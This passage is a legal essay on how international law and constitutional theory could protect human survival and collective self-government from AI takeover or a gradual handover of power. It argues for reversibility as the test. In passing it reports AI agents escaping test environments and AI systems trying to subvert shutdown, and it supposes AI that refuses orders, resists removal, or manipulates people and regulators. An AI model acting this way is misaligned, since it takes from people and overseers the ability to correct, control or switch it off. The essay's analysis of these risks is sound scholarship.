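With nuclear weapons, governments have already built a technology that could end civilisation. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons. The Court (1996) accepted that they could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and said it had to take that power and the harm to future generations into account when applying the law.

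In 1996, the judges found by eleven votes to three that no treaty or custom comprehensively prohibited nuclear weapons. States had banned biological and chemical weapons by separate treaties, but had no such treaty for nuclear ones. A 2017 treaty now bans them, but no nuclear power has joined it. The judges then considered the general rules of war, such as the requirement to distinguish civilians from soldiers. They split seven to seven, and the court held, by the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this was still so when a state's survival was at stake.

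Three of the seven dissenters had also voted against the finding that no general prohibition exists. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, argued that no state can have a right to act in a way that could destroy humankind, because international law presupposes that states and their people continue to exist. This seems right, because the other states' right to survive means very little if one state may risk everyone's survival to secure its own.

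A government racing to build superintelligence might claim that its survival is at stake because a rival could build it first. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons gives this claim little support. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a rival's research programme is not an armed attack. Any act of self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. If the government used AI in war, it could not object that the rules of war are older than AI, because the court held that they apply to future weapons.

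But such a government may not need to claim self-defence. The opinion concerned threatening or using a weapon rather than building one, and the judges noted that a weapon is illegal only if some rule prohibits it. No international rule yet prohibits building superintelligence.

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. They relied mainly on Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no equivalent for AI. Thirty years later, nine states still have about 12,000 warheads between them.

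### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits arbitrary killing and requires states to protect life by law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018), states must protect people from all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. It must take reasonable measures, but not ones that would burden it disproportionately. The duty also covers activities of companies based in its territory that directly and foreseeably endanger people in other countries.

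These rules suit reckless release much better than any existing crime does. If a government knew that a developer was about to release a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and did nothing, it could be in breach as soon as the danger arose, even if the system turned out to be harmless. People can foresee a danger without thinking it likely, as they do when they fit smoke alarms. This weakens a defence the government might raise, that a threat is not reasonably foreseeable if experts disagree about it.

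The committee is stricter about weapons. It thinks that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life, which places the burden of proof on those who want to develop and operate them. Its reasons were that autonomous weapons lack human compassion and judgement, and that it is unclear who is legally responsible for their use. These reasons could also apply to general-purpose AI systems, although such systems are not weapons.

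The committee went further on nuclear weapons than the judges had in 1996. The judges had said that whether a killing in war is arbitrary depends on the law of war. The committee considers any threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must also keep such weapons away from private groups and guard against their accidental use. Similar precautions would make sense for an AI system that could design a pathogen.

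None of this helps much against a bloodless takeover. The committee interprets the right to life as including a life with dignity, but the threats it lists to such a life are problems like pollution, disease and violent crime, which a comfortable population under machine rule would not have.

### What the climate opinion would require of a state with AI developers

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. The judges answered unanimously in July 2025 and called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They based their answer partly on treaties and partly on customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. Under customary law, states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment.

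The judges did not discuss AI. If a court applied the same reasoning to a state that hosts the leading developers, it might proceed as follows:

1. A state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. An AI system that escaped from a data centre and shut down another country's hospitals would plausibly violate them.
2. The duty begins when there is a risk, before any harm. The size of the risk depends on both probability and severity, so even a fairly small chance of killing everyone would require great care.
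3. The state must regulate private developers through laws, monitoring and enforcement. It answers for its own failure to regulate, so nobody has to show that the developers were acting on its behalf.
4. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the danger. Ignorance can help a developer on trial, but it would not excuse a capable government that had never tested the systems.
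5. It must assess the risk of especially significant projects before they go ahead. The equivalent of an environmental impact assessment might be an independent safety test before each major training run or release.
6. It may have to notify and consult other states, and it must cooperate with them. It need not conclude a treaty, but it has to make a good-faith effort to reach some form of collective action.
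7. States with more money and expertise must do more. For AI, the United States and China would have the heaviest duties.

As with the duty to prevent genocide, a state that did all this would not be in breach if a disaster happened anyway.

### Where the comparison with climate change weakens

The judges called the required standard of diligence "stringent", largely because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose 195 member countries approve its summaries line by line. Governments have not agreed on a comparable account of the dangers of AI.

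Uncertainty does not remove the duty, however. The judges held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". AI agents have already escaped from test environments, which is surely such an indication. This might be enough to require a government to test and monitor advanced systems, but it would be harder to argue that due diligence already requires it to stop their development.

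The lack of a treaty on superintelligence does not necessarily leave states without legal duties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that some high-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations. The judges disagreed and held that customary duties bind even states that have not joined those treaties. But the treaties help judges decide how much effort is enough, for example by setting a 1.5°C limit on warming, and there is no agreed figure for AI that judges could use in the same way.

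The customary duty the judges applied also concerns the environment. To extend it to AI, a lawyer would have to rely on the more general rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have given a warning. A government with an AI developer on its territory usually knows only that the developer's systems might be dangerous, so the precedent is helpful but not decisive.

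Causation is sometimes easier to prove for AI than for the climate. Nobody can trace a particular flood to one country's emissions alone, but after a reckless AI release, investigators might trace the deaths to one system, one company and one government that had failed to inspect it. The judges said that a state can be responsible for a breach without any damage, and that causation matters only when someone claims reparation. The claimant must then show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage.

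A gradual handover is more like climate change, since no single decision to automate a ministry or a factory would cause the loss. The judges required states to consider the cumulative effect of many activities, even if each is insignificant alone, which is a useful idea that criminal law mostly lacks. But the customary duty protects states from environmental damage that comes from abroad. Losing self-government is not environmental damage, and in much of a gradual handover, governments would be giving away their own people's power.

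### Self-determination and the claim to govern better

The right of peoples to self-determination is much closer to collective autonomy. Under Article 1 of the Covenant, all peoples may "freely determine their political status". The General Assembly had used the same words in resolution 1514 of December 1960, its declaration on granting independence to colonies. The resolution passed by 89 to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and the United States. It condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" as a denial of fundamental human rights.

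Colonial governments often claimed that they ruled better than the colonised could rule themselves. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the ground that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". A defender of machine rule could make the same case about humankind, arguing that people start wars and mismanage epidemics and that AI systems might do better.

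According to the third paragraph of Resolution 1514, inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". A people's right to govern itself therefore does not depend on how well it would govern.

The defender could point to the word "pretext". Colonial powers exaggerated their competence and profited from their rule, so the General Assembly may have been rejecting a dishonest claim. If machines governed better and took nothing for themselves, the claim would be honest. But the delegates knew that a lack of preparation could be real. The Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960 with fewer than 30 university graduates. Within two weeks its army mutinied and its richest province declared secession. The General Assembly adopted the resolution six months later, during the crisis.

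Colonialism was wrong partly because it ranked some peoples below others. Machines might rule everyone alike, but they would still deny peoples the right to choose their own government, as would an empire that treated all its colonies equally. Machine rule would be worse than colonialism in one respect. Tutelage under the League of Nations was supposed to end when the peoples under it were ready to govern themselves, but AI systems that kept improving could always claim that people were not ready yet.

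The comparison between colonial rule and machine rule is only an analogy. The General Assembly used "alien" to mean foreign, and no international court has applied the resolution to AI. Scholars who connect AI with colonialism are usually not writing about rule by machines. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, for example, argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies appropriate people's data much as empires appropriated land. They are criticizing how people use technology, and their argument could be correct even if machines never ruled anyone.

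The climate opinion makes the analogy a little easier to defend. The judges wrote that rising seas affect the exercise of self-determination, because they may displace populations and threaten a state's territory and its control of natural resources. Something other than a foreign government can therefore endanger a people's right to self-determination. The judges put the point cautiously, though, and were thinking of the loss of land.

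Humankind as a whole is probably not a "people" in this legal sense, but a takeover would deprive every people of self-government. A state that used AI to take control of another country would plainly violate the right to self-determination. It is less clear that a state violates it by failing to restrain a private developer, although Article 1 of the Covenant also obliges states to promote self-determination.

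### Giving power away voluntarily

A gradual handover raises a different problem because people may choose it. The day after the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, it approved resolution 1541, which deals with colonies that do not want full independence. A people may choose free association with another state, as the Cook Islands did with New Zealand in 1965, but it must keep the freedom to change its status later by democratic means. It may instead choose integration, which need not include a right to leave later, but its members must become equal citizens of the larger state, with equal rights to take part in its government.

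Applied to AI by analogy, these conditions give a sensible test. A country could delegate a great deal to machines as long as its people could take the power back. It could not defend an irreversible transfer as a form of integration, because its people would not become equal participants in the machines' decisions. Under this test, governments could automate their tax offices but could not complete a gradual handover that their people would be unable to reverse. The test does not identify the step at which a handover becomes irreversible.

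### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the first treaty on AI that mentions autonomy. Work on it began in 2019, and it opened for signature in September 2024. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) summarises the preparatory study, which concluded that existing rules did not adequately protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the effects of AI.

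Article 7 of the convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" in activities involving AI systems. Ulgen connects these two ideas in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, arguing that respecting human dignity means recognising people as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and making sure that they do not lose these abilities by using technology. She worries that people who supervise machines come to trust the machine's answer over their own judgement. On this view, a government could fail to respect autonomy by letting its officials forget how to do their work.

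Even so, Article 7 protects only individual autonomy. Article 5 is more relevant to a takeover because it requires measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. But its wording suggests a human user with a political aim, such as a party that spreads faked videos, so it would not easily cover systems that took power without anyone's direction.

The convention also has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might include a test from which a dangerous system could escape.

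The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Council's count of signatories reached 21 a month later. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists the EU's ratification without a date of entry into force, so the convention apparently binds no one yet. Signatories must meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. The EU's AI Act already binds companies in the EU.

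### Future generations

People born after a permanent takeover would have had no say in it. On 12 November 1997, UNESCO adopted a declaration on what present generations owe to future ones. Under Article 3, present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and nothing may undermine "the nature and form of human life". The first part clearly concerns survival, but the second is as vague as the "integrity of the human species" in French law, and a prosecutor or judge could hardly use it to decide whether machine rule was acceptable.

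Article 2 is more useful because it calls for every effort to ensure that future as well as present generations have "full freedom of choice as to their political, economic and social systems". This is nearly a statement of collective autonomy over time. An irreversible handover to machines would violate it even if the generation that agreed to it was happy with the result.

Other legal experts went further in 2023, adopting the Maastricht Principles, which treat future generations as holders of human rights. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the legal basis for these rights. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In 2025 its judges described present generations as "trustees of humanity", but they used this idea only to interpret existing rules, without creating a separate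 duty.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court protected future freedom without giving rights to people who do not exist yet. It held that part of the climate law was unconstitutional because it postponed too many of the cuts in emissions until after 2030. The later cuts would have to be so severe that they would restrict almost every kind of freedom. The successful claimants included young people who would still be alive when this happened. A young citizen could use similar reasoning against a law that irreversibly transferred public decisions to AI, but she would have to persuade the judges that the transfer was irreversible.

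### Which texts bind, and who can complain

| Text or rule | Whom it binds | Who can bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Covenant's right to life | Its parties, which do not include China | Individuals, if the state has accepted the complaints procedure |
| General comment No. 36 | Nobody, but courts give it weight | Nobody separately; claimants use it to interpret the Covenant |
| Customary duty to prevent environmental harm | All states | Other states, if a court has jurisdiction |
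| Resolution 1514 | Nobody directly, but the right to self-determination is also customary law | Other states, if a court has jurisdiction |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Its parties, once it is in force | No court of its own; parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means |
| UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations | Nobody | Nobody |

These duties are hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The United States has joined the Covenant but not its complaints procedure, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Where individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee, they can do so about losing their own right to vote or to take part in public affairs, which Article 25 of the Covenant protects, but not about self-determination,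 because that right belongs to peoples.

The judges said the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states. A state that has suffered no damage may therefore ask the court to order another state to stop a breach and make reparation to the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. For an irreversible loss, an order to stop the breach would be far more useful than compensation, provided it came in time.

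The General Assembly could avoid the problem of jurisdiction by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. Such an opinion needs no state's consent, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto the request. In the nuclear weapons case, several governments objected that the question was too abstract and would force the judges to speculate. The court replied that it may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise", and could do so without writing "scenarios". A question about a state's duty to regulate dangerous AI would be no more speculative than one about nuclear war.

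Such an opinion would not bind the United States or China. *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), by the London law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the climate opinion as authoritative guidance on existing obligations, and national courts can use it that way. An opinion on AI could similarly help a judge decide whether a government had properly supervised its developers.

Any complaint would have to come before a takeover. In the climate case, the International Court of Justice thought that a state might continue to exist in law after the sea had covered all its territory. A country that had lost its human government might also remain a state and keep its legal rights, but it would have no one to represent it in court.

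## What exactly the law would be protecting

A court can enforce a duty to protect the autonomous existence of humankind only if somebody has defined "autonomous existence". Survival is easy enough to recognise, but collective autonomy is harder because people have always delegated decisions to kings, generals, central banks and lately software, and much of that delegation leaves them free to govern themselves. A definition has to separate ordinary delegation from the kind that ends self-government. The three main candidates are human primacy (people remain the most intelligent beings), human control (people direct what machines do) and reversibility (people can take back whatever they have delegated).

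### The argument from human primacy

The most ambitious definition comes from a Greek legal scholar. Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, argues that human rights cannot permit superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence, which would match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Part of his argument concerns danger. If such systems are likely to be hostile, he thinks governments must end the research at least one step before it produces them. But he also argues that reliably friendly systems would be illegitimate. That argument has four steps:

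1. Legal systems take for granted that human beings are the dominant intelligence and that human welfare is the ultimate goal.
2. AI that equalled or surpassed human intelligence would give legal systems a new foundation.
3. No legal system can legitimise the destruction of its own foundations.
4. Human rights express the human-centred foundation of law, so they cannot permit such AI.

If the argument worked, it would explain why a bloodless takeover would be wrong even if nobody suffered. In *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, Tzimas (2025) extends the argument to cyborgs and to human minds copied onto computers. He would let adults enhance themselves in many ways, but not to the point where nobody could tell whether they were still human.

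Tzimas took a different view earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018). He proposed managing advanced AI for the benefit of all nations, somewhat like the deep seabed, and granting it legal personality once it was autonomous enough. He also quoted a European Parliament committee's warning that AI might challenge humanity's capacity "to be in charge of its own destiny". The committee's phrase describes collective autonomy better than his later appeal to superior intelligence does.

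### Whether law rests on superior intelligence

The treaties and declarations that Tzimas cites count against the claim that law rests on superior intelligence. Under Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Newborn babies and people in comas have these rights, although many animals can solve problems that they cannot. If intelligence were the basis of rights, a brilliant physicist would have stronger rights than her neighbours. Chesterman (2026) writes more accurately in *From Slaves to Synths?* that existing law recognises natural persons simply because they are human.

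Article 1 adds that people are endowed with reason and conscience, which gives Tzimas some support. But having reason is different from having more of it than anyone else. If astronomers discovered a cleverer species on another planet, human beings would still have the right not to be tortured.

Tzimas points out that a legal system needs a degree of equality among those it governs. This is a better argument, and it does not depend on who is cleverest. David Hume made a similar point in 1751, when he imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist or retaliate. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and that the creatures could not own property. Human beings might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence.

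This argument, however, is about an AI system's power rather than its intelligence. A system cleverer than any human being would not upset the balance if people could switch it off whenever they liked, but a much less intelligent one would if it controlled every weapon and nobody could disable it.

### Whether human law would survive superior AI

States could keep humans in control of the law even if machines became more intelligent than people. One option Chesterman lists is to reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions. An AI system could then not own a house or hold office, however intelligent it was. Alexander and Simon report that several American states have already passed or proposed laws that deny AI systems personhood.

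Chesterman is less sure that such laws would work. Licences and penalties are effective only if the state can enforce them, and a superintelligence might evade or manipulate its regulators.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) thinks that AI is already starting to fall outside the law. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for something that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. Companies build AI systems lawfully, and the systems then make decisions that no human made. Veitch argues that judging these decisions by legal rules is a category mistake.

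But the law governs horses quite well, by requiring their owners to keep them fenced and pay for the damage they do. As long as an AI system has an owner and runs in a building with an electricity supply, a court can give somebody orders. Veitch is more persuasive about AI agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own money, because there may be no owner to summon. He is also right to worry about governments that build AI so deeply into their work that they can hardly withdraw it. In both cases the trouble is that people cannot take back control, which can happen even if the systems are not superintelligent.

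### Rights for machines that people can switch off

Alexander and Simon argue that some future AI systems could have fundamental rights without people losing the power to switch them off. Their criteria for having such rights include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, the ability to keep promises, and perhaps consciousness. They do not think any current system qualifies, and they do not recommend building one that would.

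A system that met these criteria would have a right to "continuity of existence", comparable to a person's right to life, and a weaker right to liberty. Deleting the system would violate its right to exist. Switching it off would restrict only its liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's, if its current state and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) were saved. Switching it off would be milder than quarantine in one way, because the system would experience nothing while it was off.

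Alexander and Simon base their procedure for suspending dangerous AI systems on the law of quarantine and psychiatric commitment. A trusted AI system without rights would monitor the others and suspend any that became dangerous. A board of human beings and AI persons would then review each suspension. A representative would speak for the suspended system, and the government might periodically have to justify keeping it off. Alexander and Simon expect a system would have less reason to resist suspension if it had a credible promise of being restarted.

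If they are right, machines could have rights without human beings losing theirs, which weakens Tzimas's case for a ban. But their off-switch does not guarantee collective autonomy. Suppose an AI person runs a country's hospitals and nobody else knows how to. The board could lawfully suspend it, but patients would start dying within hours, so people would have no realistic way of using their right to switch it off. The board's composition also matters, because if AI members could outvote the human ones and no parliament could change the rules, people would need the machines' permission to switch a machine off.

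### Whether a legal order can authorise its own replacement

Legal systems sometimes provide for their own end. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 set out how an elected assembly would write its successor. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, will expire under Article 146 when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In 1982 the British Parliament ended its power to make law for Canada.

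Tzimas could answer that in each of these cases people replaced one human legal order with another, so the deeper foundation survived. Veitch offers some support for this reply, arguing that a supreme court cannot question its own authority to decide cases without undermining its status as a supreme court, so some assumptions cannot be challenged from inside the system. This seems to be the best version of the premise, but it changes the foundation to people's power to make and remake their own laws, which is what survived in South Africa, Germany and Canada. People would still have that power if a machine were cleverer than they were, provided it could not overrule them.

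Protecting a foundation of the legal system is also a poor reason for a ban. Chesterman recalls that in the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone could still treat husband and wife as one person in law. Roman law treated slaves as property. Lawyers could have defended either rule by saying that no legal system can legitimise the destruction of its foundations, and they would have been wrong. Tzimas therefore needs to show that this foundation deserves protection. The obvious reason is that self-government is valuable, in which case the law should protect self-government itself.

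Tzimas accepts that law would continue if superintelligence arrived. He expects a "post-human" legal system in which human rights become part of a wider set of rights that people share with machines.

Protecting human primacy would also put the limit in the wrong place. The law would prohibit a superintelligent medical researcher that people could switch off at any time, yet allow a gradual handover to systems that were cheaper than human workers but no more intelligent.

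### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013. Many governments and campaigners agree that a person should stay in charge of decisions to kill, but states have not adopted a treaty requiring this.

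They failed again in November 2026, when a conference in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Before the conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, wondered whether it would be another missed opportunity. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

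In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition of meaningful human control, which requires a system to meet two conditions. It must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, so a weapon would not fire when its commander had good reason to hold fire. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

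A person can have the final say over a machine and still have little control. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators relied on that classification when they decided to fire. A minister who signs a thousand automated decisions a day relies on the machine in much the same way.

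For collective autonomy, the more serious problem is whose control counts. A general might command an army of robots that understand his reasons perfectly and never disobey. If he knew how they worked and accepted responsibility for everything they did, his control would be as meaningful as anyone could ask, and he could use it to rule the world. Humankind would then have lost its autonomy to one man and his machines, although a human being was in control throughout.

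Human control is still a sensible rule for weapons and other uses of AI where a single mistake can kill. But as a definition of collective autonomy, it is too weak to exclude the general, and it can also be too strict, since a people may reasonably decide that nobody needs to supervise its traffic lights.

### Reversibility

A definition based on reversibility might read as follows. *Humankind keeps its collective autonomy as long as people can, by a decision they make together, take back any public power that they have delegated to machines, within a reasonable time and at a cost they can bear.*

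This definition concerns the power to decide and does not require every decision to be reversible. A government cannot undo a war or bring back an extinct species, whether or not it acted on a machine's advice. But after a bad decision, people can dismiss whoever made it and choose differently next time. They would lose that ability in a takeover, even a bloodless one.

The words "by a decision they make together" exclude the general with the robot army, because only he could take back what he had delegated to the robots, and nobody could take it from him.

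A legal right to reverse a decision may be worthless in practice if reversing it would be too slow, expensive or harmful. British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016, and Britain left in January 2020. Leaving was expensive, but membership had been reversible. A country that could switch off its AI systems only by letting much of its population starve would have no practical way to reverse its dependence on them, even if its constitution allowed it.

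An expiry date is not enough either. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By then the government had banned every other party, and a parliament of its own supporters renewed the Act.

People can keep their autonomy without ever using the power to take decisions back. If they are happy with an AI system that runs the railways, they may leave it in place for centuries. But a system that chose what people read and whom they talked to could make sure they never wanted to remove it. The definition must therefore also require that the systems do not manipulate the people deciding whether to keep them. Compliance would be hard to prove, because teaching, advertising and ordinary politics also change what people want.

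People may not know whether they can take back a power they have delegated to an AI system until they try. Hospitals regularly test their emergency generators for a similar reason. A ministry that pays benefits could likewise work without its AI system for one week a year. If the payments stopped arriving, a court would have evidence that the ministry could no longer take back what it had delegated.

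Drills would test people's skills better than they would test whether AI systems obey, because a system trying to stay on might comply with a test that it expected to last a week but resist a permanent shutdown. Alexander and Simon mention research in which AI systems tried, under certain conditions, to subvert a shutdown.

### How the definitions handle hard examples

The three definitions give different answers in five examples:

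| Example | Human primacy | Human control | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autopilot | Allowed | Allowed if a pilot supervises it | Allowed if pilots can still fly by hand |
| A central bank run by an algorithm | Allowed if the algorithm is good only at banking | Not allowed if nobody can overrule its decisions | Allowed if the legislature can restore human management |
| A people votes to be governed by AI | Not allowed if the AI equals or surpasses human intelligence | Not allowed | Allowed only if later voters can end the arrangement |
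| An AI blocks a nuclear war against orders | Depends on how intelligent the AI is | Not allowed | Allowed if people can still remove the AI |
| Gradual handover | Allowed if the systems are no more intelligent than people | May be allowed if officials still approve decisions | Not allowed once people cannot take power back |

People who rarely do a job themselves may be unable to do it when they suddenly have to. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly and the pilots had full control of it, but they handled it wrongly and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

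Democracies already delegate important decisions to bodies that voters cannot direct, such as central banks. A 1998 Act of Parliament lets the Bank of England set interest rates, but Parliament can repeal the Act, and the Treasury can give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances. If an algorithm took over the Bank's decisions on the same terms, Britain would keep its collective autonomy as long as it still had enough economists who could do the work. The European Central Bank would be a harder case, because every EU member state would have to ratify a treaty amendment to change its independence. That difficulty is tolerable with human bankers, who retire and have to be replaced, but it would be more worrying with an algorithm that might stay for good.

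The AI that blocks a nuclear war is the most difficult of the five. If a president ordered an attack and the system controlling the missiles refused to launch them, many people would be grateful. They admire Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm without being able to prove it. A strict rule of human control would forbid the machine from doing something similar.

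Under a reversibility rule, one refusal would not end collective autonomy, because the president is one person and the legislature could have the system removed the next day. If the legislature had designed the system to refuse such orders, the refusal would even be an exercise of collective autonomy. Collective autonomy would end if the system also prevented its own removal on the ground that people might start a war without it. The system would then be deciding permanently what people may do, however good its reasons. A law could therefore tolerate a machine that refuses to act, provided it does not resist being removed. The law should still require an investigation after an unexpected refusal, since the next one might be mistaken.

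Reversibility is also the only one of the three definitions that reliably covers a completed gradual handover. But there may be no single step that makes the handover irreversible. A country could automate its tax office, then its courts and then its army, and be able to reverse any one of these changes as long as the other two institutions still had human staff. A regulator who assessed each change separately would approve all three, so somebody would have to assess them together.

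### Whether people may consent to losing their autonomy

If collective autonomy means that people decide how they are governed, perhaps they should be free to choose government by machines. Tzimas briefly raises this possibility in his 2025 article, writing that a radically democratic process might let humanity choose "its absorption by a superior species". He answers mainly that this would be a leap into uncertainty, and appeals to Habermas's idea that human beings share an identity as a species. But uncertainty is a reason to be careful, and voters accept some whenever they approve a new constitution.

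Elected representatives have voted to end self-government before. In 1933 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, could not pay its debts. Its legislature asked Britain to suspend its constitution, and from 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed by Britain ruled it. Britain had promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself and its people asked for it. Newfoundlanders voted in 1948 to join Canada, and it became a province in 1949.

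Newfoundland's arrangement with Britain was reversible only because Britain kept its promise to return power. Newfoundlanders could have done little if Britain had refused. If people handed power to an AI system that had promised to return it, they would likewise depend on the system to keep its promise.

John Stuart Mill considered a permanent transfer of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859), that of a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill generally opposed interfering with people's choices about their own lives because he valued their liberty. But he made an exception for this man, writing that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." By selling himself, the man gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

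Robert Nozick, by contrast, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Someone might want the money for his family more than he wants his own freedom, and stopping him would overrule the most important decision of his life. People make other choices they cannot undo, such as having a child. Mill could reply that a parent still has many decisions to make, while a slave's owner can overrule any decision the slave makes.

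The case against consent is stronger for a people than for an individual. Nozick's seller gives away only his own freedom, but a majority that votes for permanent machine rule also gives away the minority's, even if the majority is 99%. Even a unanimous vote would leave out everyone born later. About 130 million people are born each year, so within 20 years about 2.6 billion people would have been born under an arrangement they had no vote on and never could. Rousseau argued in 1762 that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children.

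The French revolutionaries included a similar principle in their Declaration of Rights of 1793, that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson had used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. People live longer now, so the period would be longer, but a mandate for an AI system could lapse in the same way unless voters renewed it.

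Taken literally, the principle of 1793 is too strict. People inherit laws and debts they did not choose, but they can repeal a law or renegotiate a debt as long as they have the power to govern themselves. A permanent handover would take away that power.

### Whether a ban on consenting is itself a loss of autonomy

Some constitutions already forbid majorities from abolishing self-government. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars parliament from amending the principles that protect human dignity and democracy, even unanimously. The drafters remembered that parliament had voted its powers away in 1933. A similar clause could prohibit any irreversible transfer of public power to machines.

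In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court held that only the German people, not their institutions, could decide to give up the country's sovereignty to a European federal state. The court also named areas in which German voters must keep real influence as long as the country remains sovereign, including criminal law, the use of force by the police and the army, the main decisions on taxes and spending, and cultural matters such as education. A legislator could start with this list when deciding which powers people must always be able to take back from machines. The judgment does not imply that Germans could choose to be ruled permanently by AI, however, because in a European federation they would still vote for those who governed them.

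The obvious objection is that an unamendable clause takes away a choice. The people who adopt it bind their successors, just as they say a handover to machines would. A democrat might say that a people not trusted with this decision is not really governing itself.

The objection is correct that the clause removes an option, but the clause leaves later generations free to decide everything else, including how much to delegate and for how long. After a permanent handover, the machines could overrule any decision those generations made. The clause also lets people who want machine rule have nearly all of it, as long as they and later generations can end it.

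The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which some 68,000 people had signed by late 2025 according to Chesterman, gives consent a different role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Public support could then help justify building such a system, but it would not follow that the same public could make the system's power permanent.

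A harder objection is that some benefits might depend on permanence. Suppose AI systems could prevent all wars, but only if no government could ever switch them off. If any state could disable them, an aggressor would do so on the first day of its attack. Insisting on reversibility might then mean choosing a future with wars, perhaps including a nuclear war, over a safe one.

States could partly solve this problem by making the systems reversible only through a joint decision, for example by three quarters of all governments, so that humankind could still switch them off but no single aggressor could. Three quarters of governments might still make a terrible mistake. If the only alternative were near-certain extinction, permanent machine rule might be the better choice, since extinction would also end human self-government. But anyone who made that claim would have to show that no reversible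 arrangement could work, and the machines that stood to gain power should not judge the evidence.

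## Which legal instrument could carry the rule

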